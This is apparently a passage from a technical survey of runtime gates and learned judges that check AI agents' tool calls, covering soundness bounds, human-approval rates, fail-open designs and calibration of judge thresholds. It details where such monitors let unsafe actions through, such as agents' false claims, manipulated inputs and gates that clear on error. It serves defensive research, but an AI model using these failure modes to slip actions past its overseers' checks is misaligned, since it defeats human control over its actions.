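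A certificate supports only a narrow claim. A text-recognition program might certify with 93% confidence that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear in a screenshot, and label the text as untrusted. This doesn't show that anyone should pay Vendor A, just as reading an account number correctly from an invoice doesn't establish that the account belongs to the supplier. Zhang and colleagues therefore base trust on the user's instruction, information from the browser or operating system about where content came from, and approved lists stored outside the page.

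The host can still use the agent's claims to find evidence. If the agent reports that the fee is on the bank's statement for payment 17, the host can fetch that statement and pass the recorded fee to the gate. A wrong claim wastes a lookup but can't authorise a payment.

The meaning of a failed lookup also depends on the tool. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a search timeout doesn't prove that no matching record exists, and that a hotel room listed as available is not a reservation. A gate that treated the timeout as proof that there is no record, or the listing as proof of a booking, could produce a false clear.

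A learned model can count as a source if the policy says so in advance. In the travel contract, both sides agree on a model and a prompt for rating hotels. The Airlock records the first rating for a given hotel and set of evidence, so the agent can't keep requesting ratings until one reaches 7. This guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The hotels may still be bad, especially if someone writes a description to impress the model.

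### When the evidence can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues allow for errors in the programs that issue certificates. For an action whose required facts include some unsupported ones, they bound the chance that the model's false claims lead the gate to allow it:

δ₁ + δ₂ + the sum of ε over the unsupported facts.

Here δ₁ is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ₂ is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate, and ε is the chance that a checking program wrongly certifies a given fact. If δ₁ is 0.5%, δ₂ is 0.1% and there are two facts with an ε of 1% each, the bound is 2.6%. This bound is loose because the gate needs a certificate for every fact and would allow the action only if both false certificates appeared. But the bound isn't zero, so the gate is sound only if the certificates and lists are correct and nothing bypasses it.

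Requiring several programs to agree lowers the chance of a false clear but causes more refusals. To trust a source, the gate needs at least one certificate that marks it as trusted and none that marks it as untrusted. If two programs make independent errors and each wrongly trusts 5% of bad sources, both wrongly trust the same bad source only 0.25% of the time. If each also wrongly distrusts 5% of good sources, the gate rejects 9.75% of good sources. The benefit disappears if an attacker controls everything that both programs read.

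In tests on 200 complete tasks and 120 browser tasks, the system carried out no unsafe actions, although with samples of this size the true rates could be as high as about 3% and 4%. Without the cross-checks between programs, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got past the gate. When Zhang and colleagues replayed 500 items using certificates from real page and text readers, the gate's decision became stricter 117 times and never became more permissive. Any stricter decision that stopped a safe action was an over-refusal caused by an imperfect reader.

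When evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, the gate can also escalate the action to the user.

### Telling the agent what went wrong

Many refused calls are unsafe as submitted but easy to correct, such as an attempt to change an order before the customer has confirmed. Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining the refusal helps, using two versions of LeanGuard. One returned a message saying only that the call had not run. The other named the failed rule and suggested a next step, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. Five language models each ran 278 τ²-bench tasks once with each version.

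| | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | none | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later completed correctly | not applicable | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in completed actions from 34 to 48 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but over 90% of refused actions were still never completed. Agents also sent the same call again and got the same answer after 22% of refusals with an explanation, compared with 30% of refusals without one.

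The effect on whole tasks is less certain. The two-point gain from explanations could be chance (*p* = 0.13), and so could the remaining 1.8-point gap to agents without a gate (*p* = 0.21). Four of the five models did better with explanations, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did 4.7 points worse. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only without explanations, the gate never refused an action when explanations were on, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

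When a gate refuses a call and then clears a corrected one, the refusal may still have been correct. If the policy requires the customer to confirm a change, the first call is unsafe until the customer agrees. After that, the same change is safe and the gate clears it. The evaluator should record the first call as an unsafe action refused and the second as a safe action cleared. The benefit of explaining the refusal appears in the number of retries and completed tasks, while the over-refusal rate on first submissions can stay the same.

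### Letting the gate propose a correction

Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for corrections. The search tries up to 32 possible changes to a refused call, in order of preference, and returns the first it can prove acceptable under the policy. They ran it on recorded refusals after the experiments had finished, so no agent received a suggestion.

Of the 1,613 policy refusals in the recordings, 252 were due to wrong argument values, which an edited call could fix. The others needed something else, such as a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, and some needed no call because the action was forbidden or already done. The search found a proved correction for 88 of the 252, or 35%, taking a median of 2 milliseconds and never more than 70. Using all 88 corrections would resolve only about 5% of the policy refusals.

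A proof that the policy allows a corrected call doesn't prove that the user wants it. Of the 88 corrections, 64 send a refund to the original payment method and 18 pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. A customer may have closed the original account or want to use the certificate before it expires.

The search includes a condition for preserving the user's intent, but the builder has to write it. In the paper's example, an account has 40 of its 100 units left and the agent proposes spending 70. Spending 40 is a valid correction only if the task allows a smaller amount. The same problem arises with the sixth invoice payment. When the fees are unknown, the gate can prove that paying 59 of the 80 euros is safe, since the highest possible total is then 999.90. This suits a user who asked to pay as much as possible today, but a user who asked to settle the invoice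 would still owe 21 euros and might face a late charge.

A builder can therefore list which arguments the gate may change without asking. Correcting the format of an amount is usually harmless. The gate should change the amount, the payee or the source of the money only if the user's instruction left it open or the user agrees. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact arguments, so permission for one refund can't authorise a different one.

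Some evidence suggests that the proved corrections are useful. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself. The task succeeded in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't show that delivering the corrections would have produced the same success, because an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing better in general.

The corrected call still has to pass the normal check, so a bad correction can harm the user's task but can't break the policy. When computing the clear rate, the evaluator should keep the original call's label and result, and record the correction as a new proposal written by the gate. If the gate replaces a safe call with another safe call, the original counts as an over-refusal, even if the task succeeds.

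### What a person's approval does to the guarantee

Human approval keeps the guarantee when the policy itself requires that approval. For example, if payments above 500 euros need the finance director's approval, the gate clears such a payment only if it finds a genuine approval for it. If the director approves a bad payment without reading it, the gate has still enforced the rule, because the rule requires only the director's approval.

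The approval has to be specific. In LeanGuard, a confirmation covers one action with its exact arguments, the relevant records at that moment and the details shown to the user. It works only once, and the user can revoke it before it is used. A confirmation to pay the paper supplier 80 euros can't authorise a payment of 90 euros or a second payment of 80.

A person can also supply a missing fact, for instance by reading the fee from a bank statement. The gate then checks the rule as usual. It remains sound if the builder is willing to treat this person as a trusted source, whose facts are assumed to be correct.

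If a person is allowed to approve an action that the gate could not show to be safe, the gate no longer guarantees that approved actions follow the policy. A payment that takes the total to 1,050 euros still breaks the 1,000-euro limit after someone approves it, and the only protection left is the chance that the person notices.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

That chance can be low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

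Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts might therefore help, but testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use. Most of the requested commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. The planted commands are better evidence of how carefully users check. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody has shown that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

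The study has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the results don't show how often people over-refuse. The company also published the study to support a change to its own product. The classifier's 89% applies only to these commands, and auto mode caught far fewer unsafe actions in the independent test described earlier.

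The published counts also show that the testers added little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%, which is even lower than their rate for dangerous commands overall. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone.

### Escalating fewer actions

At these rates, sending a sound gate's refusals to a person can let unsafe actions through. The gate in the earlier worked example refuses 190 safe and 50 unsafe actions. If the builder sends all 240 refusals to a person who stops 13.6% of the unsafe actions, that person approves about 43 of the 50. Nearly all the safe work may go ahead, but the system goes from no false clears to about 43.

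The gate can reduce this number by escalating only what it cannot decide. If it can show that 45 of the 50 unsafe actions break the policy, it should refuse those. The person then sees 195 actions, of which five are unsafe, and, approving at the same rate as before, lets through about four of the five. A better option is to ask the person a question with a definite answer, such as whether the bank received the earlier order, and let the gate decide based on the answer.

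Some teams already reserve human approval for a few kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every call by hand when the agent works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website and include no figures on what the reviewers catch. The approach makes sense because reviewers who see fewer requests have more time for each, but how many more dangerous actions they stop as a result remains unmeasured.

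How an evaluator counts human approval in the clear rate depends on the policy and on what the person does. If the policy requires approval, a request without it is unsafe and the gate is right to refuse it. The approved request then counts as a safe action that the gate clears. If a person supplies a fact, the evaluator counts the resubmission like any other call with new evidence. If a person overrides the gate, the action stays in the escalated column. If that action was unsafe, the evaluator must also report it as a false clear by the whole system, because it was carried out.

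## Checking that fewer refusals did not cost soundness

A gate's clear rate can rise because its builder proved more actions safe or because the builder deleted a check. Anyone who has lowered over-refusal therefore needs separate evidence that the gate still never clears an unsafe action.

### An acceptance test

A change passes if somebody has proved every newly cleared action safe under the same policy and the same assumptions as before. The proof has to consider each action together with its history. Let *P* be the set of all safe pairs of a history and a proposed action. Let *A* be the pairs that can arise under the old gate and that it clears, and let *B* be the same for the new gate. The builder has to show that

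*B* \ *A* ⊆ *P*,

where *B* \ *A* means the pairs in *B* that are not in *A*. If the old gate was sound, *A* already lies within *P*, so the new gate is sound too.

Histories matter because a new rule can make an old one unsafe. The gate that enforces a cap of 1,000 euros a day does so by clearing up to ten payments of at most 100 euros each. To let larger invoices through, its builder adds a rule that clears any payment that keeps the day's total within 1,000 euros. The agent pays three invoices of 100 euros and then one of 600, which the new rule correctly clears because the total is only 900. But the old rule counts payments without adding up their amounts, so it would still clear six more of 100 euros each and let the total reach 1,500. The gate is no longer sound, even though every payment the new rule clears is safe. Dropping the old rule restores soundness, and the new rule still clears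 every safe payment.

A solver can check rules about single calls, but rules that depend on earlier calls need an argument that covers every possible sequence of calls. The argument for the running total is short. The total starts at zero, and the gate clears a payment only if the new total is at most 1,000, so no sequence of cleared payments can exceed the cap.

The table applies the test to common ways of reducing over-refusal.

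| Change | Effect on the guarantee | What the builder has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up payments instead of counting them | Keeps it | The new rule implies the policy after every history |
| Give the solver more time | Keeps it | A time-out still leads to a refusal |
| Accept proofs from the agent | Keeps it | The gate writes the statement and a trusted program checks the proof |
| Read actual fees from the bank | Moves an assumption | The recorded fees are final |
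| Describe a tool that nobody had modelled | Moves an assumption | The description includes every effect |
| Loosen a rule | Gives up the old guarantee | The policy's owner wants the new rule |
| Accept the agent's own claims as facts | Gives it up | How often the claims are false |
| Raise the score at which a learned judge blocks | Gives it up | How many more unsafe actions get through |
| Clear an action when a check fails with an error | Gives it up | How often errors occur, and on which actions |
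| Let a person override refusals | Gives it up | How many unsafe actions the person stops |

Moving an assumption can be worthwhile. Reading the bank's fees removes a refusal and relies on a record that the company probably trusts already. But the builder should write the assumption down and name someone to check it, because the old proof did not need that assumption.

Loosening a rule is different because the gate can remain sound under the new rule. A gate that clears everything is sound under a policy that allows everything. If the policy's owner decides that the daily limit was always meant to apply to each department separately, the change corrects a mistake, and the builder has to prove the gate sound under the corrected rule. If the builder loosens the limit just to raise the clear rate, the higher rate and the old safety claim refer to different policies.

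### Combining gates

Builders can also reduce over-refusal by running two gates and allowing an action if either clears it. This arrangement stays sound under two conditions. First, both gates must have a record of every action that took effect, including those the other gate cleared. Second, each gate must clear an action only after showing that the whole history stays within the policy. Either gate's approval then shows that the action is safe. The rule that counts payments meets the first condition but fails the second because it ignores the amounts.

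Suppose a company has one gate for invoices and another for refunds, and each enforces the 1,000-euro cap by adding up only the payments it has cleared itself. The agent pays 1,000 euros in invoices. The refund gate has recorded no payments, so it clears another 1,000 euros, and the agent has spent twice the cap. Either gate would have been sound if all payments had gone through it.

The company could split the cap into 600 euros for invoices and 400 for refunds. This is sound, but the refund gate would refuse a 500-euro refund even on a day without invoices. Gates that checked a shared total would allow it.

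*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) treats each gate as a small automaton and gives conditions for verifying several together. If no two gates observe the same events, they cannot interfere, and verifying them takes only polynomial time. If they share events, the builder has to prove each gate correct under stated assumptions about the others, which can take exponential time. Gates that don't interfere can still let the agent exceed the shared budget. The invoice and refund gates observe different payments and each keeps its own total within 1,000 euros, but neither checks the sum.

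Builders can also require every gate to approve an action. This combination is sound if one of the gates is sound for the whole policy, or if each reliably enforces its own part. Adding a gate this way can add refusals but never remove them. If two gates each wrongly refuse 8% of safe actions, together they refuse between 8% and 16%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Gates with memory can cause further refusals. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) studies several such gates, including a resource budget, that judge the same action. Suppose the budget gate approves a 300-euro payment and deducts it from the day's allowance, and another gate then refuses the payment. The money never leaves the account, but the remaining allowance is now 300 euros too low, so the budget gate may later refuse safe payments. The host program can avoid this by reserving the amount and releasing it as soon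 as any gate refuses.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) shows how to test a combination of monitors. Its experiment runs two mandatory monitors on a real agent workflow, with a script of 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests in place of a language model. For each set of active monitors, it counts the unsafe requests that ran and the safe ones that the monitors blocked.

### What a clean test shows

Six unsafe requests are enough to find a wiring mistake but not to estimate a false-clear rate. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false clears in *n* unsafe cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

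*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Unsafe cases, none cleared | The false-clear rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A gate that wrongly clears none of 300 unsafe test cases could still have a false-clear rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 independent unsafe attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one through.

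The bound is weaker still for the part of the gate that changed. If a new rule affects only refunds, and only 10 of the 300 unsafe cases are refunds, the other 290 don't test it. The false-clear rate on unsafe refunds could be as high as 26%. The test is also invalid if the builder finds a false clear, fixes that case and reruns the same 300 cases, because they are no longer an independent sample.

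A proof covers all cases, including those that nobody thought to test. Testing is still useful because a single false clear shows that the gate is unsound or that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves uncovered

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a gate's soundness proof mechanically, but a builder can misread what the check has established. For example, Lean accepts a placeholder called "sorry" in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning. Sankar and colleagues therefore run a script that rejects any exported theorem that depends on "sorry" or on a nonstandard axiom.

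LeanGuard's soundness theorem holds for every policy written in its rule language, so it still holds after someone deletes a rule. A successful build is therefore no evidence that a change to the rules was harmless. The builder has to compare the old and new rules in a separate check.

The proof also does not cover the adapter that derives facts from the company's records. A builder would have to change this adapter to fix the price fault that caused 72 of LeanGuard's stopped calls. If the fix rounded 1,000.40 euros down to 1,000, the gate could clear a payment over the limit even though every proof still held.

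Sankar and colleagues also measured violations of the original written policy by asking a language model to look for executed calls that broke it. The model flagged 9.7% of episodes without a gate and 6.5% with LeanGuard and explained refusals, although LeanGuard's formal policy allowed every executed call in the second group. An audit of 88 flagged episodes found errors by the model, which had objected to 18 roaming activations that the records justified. It also found requirements that nobody had turned into formal rules and incorrect records of customer consent. These last two problems are real gaps, and no proof about the evaluator would reveal them. The other assumptions behind a sound gate, such as complete mediation, also need checking outside the proof.

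### What a learned judge can offer instead

When a rule depends on what a text means, the builder may have no exact condition to prove. A learned judge can still have a statistical guarantee, but this only limits the rate of missed violations, so some may still occur.

The information a judge receives limits how low its false-block rate can be at each miss rate, and these lowest rates form a frontier. A judge on the frontier can block fewer safe actions only by missing more unsafe ones. More information cannot make the frontier worse, but Ray notes that it may not improve the frontier at the point the builder cares about.

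In Anthropic's auto mode, the second check sharply cut false blocks on real traffic but raised the share of missed data exfiltration attempts from 1.8% to 5.7%. Those percentages come from Anthropic's test on 1,000 synthetic attempts, as reported by the blog gu-log (2026).

Using several judges doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Suppose two judges look for the same violation, and the gate blocks an action if either objects. Each judge misses 10% of unsafe actions and blocks 8% of safe ones. By Ray's bounds, the pair misses between 0% and 10% of unsafe actions and blocks between 8% and 16% of safe ones. If both judges always make the same mistakes, the pair has the same error rates as one judge.

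Conformal calibration sets a judge's threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen target *τ*. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* unsafe actions that resemble those the gate will meet.
2. Have the judge score each one, with higher scores meaning more risk.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by *τ* and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at or above it. If *k* is zero, block everything.

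If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the *k*-th lowest is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than *τ*. This guarantee holds however good or bad the judge is, but a poor judge will block many safe actions.

This explains why all 23 of Ray's judges blocked everything at a 5% target. Half of his 35 malicious instructions is at most 18 examples, and (18 + 1) × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples, however good the judge is.

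At a 10% target, *k* is one, so the malicious instruction with the lowest score sets the threshold, and one unusual example can have a large effect. Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of legitimate instructions at this target, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of malicious instructions, but the upper limit on its miss rate was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

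Ray tried four targets for each judge, which gave 92 combinations. In 24, the gate blocked everything. In 26, the upper limit on the miss rate met the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper limit did not.

A better judge can block far fewer safe calls. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, also with a 10% target, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters blocked every safe call. The 3-billion version blocked 58% of them and the 7-billion version 3%. The set is small, so these rates are rough.

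A task with many steps needs a stricter target at each step. To keep the chance that a 20-step task is unsafe below 5%, Ray's basic method allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 unsafe examples. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids dividing the target by 20, so 19 tasks could be enough. But those tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will produce with the gate in place, and refusals change what an agent does. In Ray's simulation of 20-step tasks, where the assumptions held by design, 9.5% of tasks were unsafe with a 10% target.

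The guarantee described so far is also an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose miss rate exceeds the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee that holds for all but a small share of calibration sets, but it requires a stricter threshold and usually more data. Showing a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 unsafe examples with no misses, by the formula for clean tests, compared with the minimum of 19 above. The standard bound in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which also handles errors of varying size, would require 738 error-free examples for the same target.

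A judge that misses only 5% of violations overall could still miss half of those that involve a wrong payee. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each role that an argument plays in a tool call. Roles with too few examples share a threshold with other high-risk roles. Arguments in the same call sequence can be related, so counting each as an independent example overstates how much data the builder has.

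Some judges give only a yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes searching for the system prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic while keeping the certified miss rate below the target. The certificate has to account for this search, because the best of many prompts may have scored well by chance.

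All these guarantees weaken if someone manipulates the judge's input, because the new cases may no longer resemble the calibration examples. A builder can still safely add a judge to a sound gate if the judge can only refuse actions. The gate then keeps its guarantee, but the judge's false blocks add to over-refusal.

### Gates that clear on error

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) deliberately built gates that fail open. If a gate's own code raises an error, the harness records the error and runs the call anyway.

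They tested four gates on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed call even if the airline's policy forbids it. One gate checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, another checks changes to baggage, and a third blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks writes to records the agent has not read. When a gate refuses a call, the agent gets a reason and can try again.

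With GPT-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 new runs. The share of tasks that would succeed five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. Without the gates, 78% of the failures had left the database wrong without any error message. The gates helped by stopping writes that would have ruined the task. With the more capable GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they did not repeat it.

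Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in the gates would not cause new wrong refusals. There is a reasonable case for this when the tools themselves check nothing, since an agent whose gate crashes is no worse off than an agent without one. They also don't claim to make agents safe in general. However, these gates are not sound, because a forbidden call can run whenever the relevant check crashes. If LeanGuard had failed open, the 72 calls with the price fault could have run without a completed check.

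Failing open also does not prevent wrong refusals by a gate that is working as written. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused write with the benchmark's reference solution for the task.

| Gate | Refusals | Refused writes absent from the reference solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
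| Basic economy (tested but left out of the final four) | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |

By this standard, 63 of the 320 refusals were wrong. The baggage gate made 40 of them and the read-before-write gate made 20, though some of those 20 may have been correct, because an agent can attempt a write that appears in the reference solution too early. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered task success.

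The gain did not extend to every setting. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One retail gate had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. In the airline tests, the agent may have improved partly because of the explanations it received, and not only because of the blocks.

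A builder can add a fail-open gate after a sound one, with permission only to refuse. If the fail-open gate crashes, the sound gate's decision stands. Used alone, a fail-open gate is better suited to actions that are easy to undo than to payments.

### Can a model tell which clauses are checkable?

Before building any of these gates, someone has to decide which policy clauses a program can check and which need a judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. A program that looked only for the word "conflict" would approve inadequate disclosures. Sending the date comparison to a judge would just waste a model call.

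Rhodes tested whether language models can sort such conditions themselves. Four models from three companies labelled 832 conditions as checkable or as needing judgement, producing about 22,000 labels across several versions of the test. He calls checkable conditions "decidable", which here means only that a fixed procedure can settle them without interpretation. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

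Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions as checkable, while Llama-3.1 classified 145 as checkable. On 73 conditions from the rules of a real credit agent, GPT-4o classified more as checkable than Llama-3.1 did, 62 compared with 48.

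Accepting only the conditions that all four models called checkable helped with the regulations, where 97% of the accepted conditions were checkable. But they included only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, only 83% of the accepted conditions were checkable, compared with 67% of all conditions. The models tended to make the same mistakes on these rules, possibly because conditions with names such as "customer_consent_logged" look like simple database lookups.

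More detailed instructions increased agreement on the regulations more than they increased accuracy. When they turned disagreement into a unanimous verdict, that verdict was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for verdicts that were unanimous from the start. The correct labels came from another language model, so these percentages are less certain. Kappa doesn't depend on those labels. It was also low, at 0.34 to 0.48, in a separate test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

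Rhodes proposes testing the check instead of trusting the label. In his procedure, COVER, a model writes a check for each condition. COVER accepts the check only if enough of the facts it uses come from records the agent cannot write. The check's result must also change when those facts change, and stay the same when only the record's wording changes. A check on "customer_consent_logged" fails because the agent writes that field itself. If a check crashes or lacks a field, COVER sends the condition to a judge.

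COVER accepted 20 conditions from the credit agent's rules, but 3 of them needed judgement. It rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable, but it also accepted fewer checkable ones. The test used 36 artificial records. Given those 3 errors, passing COVER doesn't prove that a check is faithful to its clause, so a builder who needs a sound gate still has to review each check.

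Rhodes also reports a preliminary enforcement run on synthetic data with an older version of the test, which compared each check with a reference judge. The run automated about 33% of the evaluations and was about five points less accurate than the judge, entirely because it flagged too much. Automation caused no missed violations, but only by the reference judge's standard. Rhodes bases none of his main claims on this run.

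### Safe roles for a fallible model

A fallible model can help build a sound gate if its mistakes can cause refusals or extra work but cannot make the gate clear an action. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft LeanGuard's rules, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. Drafting rules needs the most care because, if reviewers miss an error that makes a rule too loose, the gate will enforce the wrong rule and its proof will still hold. Reviewers should therefore test each draft on matched pairs of safe and unsafe actions, and compare it with the written policy clause by clause.

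Proposing proofs is safer because, in a design like the Airlock, a wrong proof leads only to a refusal.

A builder can also use models to choose the order in which it tests possible checks. COVER first tries the conditions that all the models label checkable, then the others while time and money remain. Any condition it does not reach goes to a judge. If the models label the wrong conditions checkable, the builder wastes some tests and leaves more decisions to the judge than necessary.
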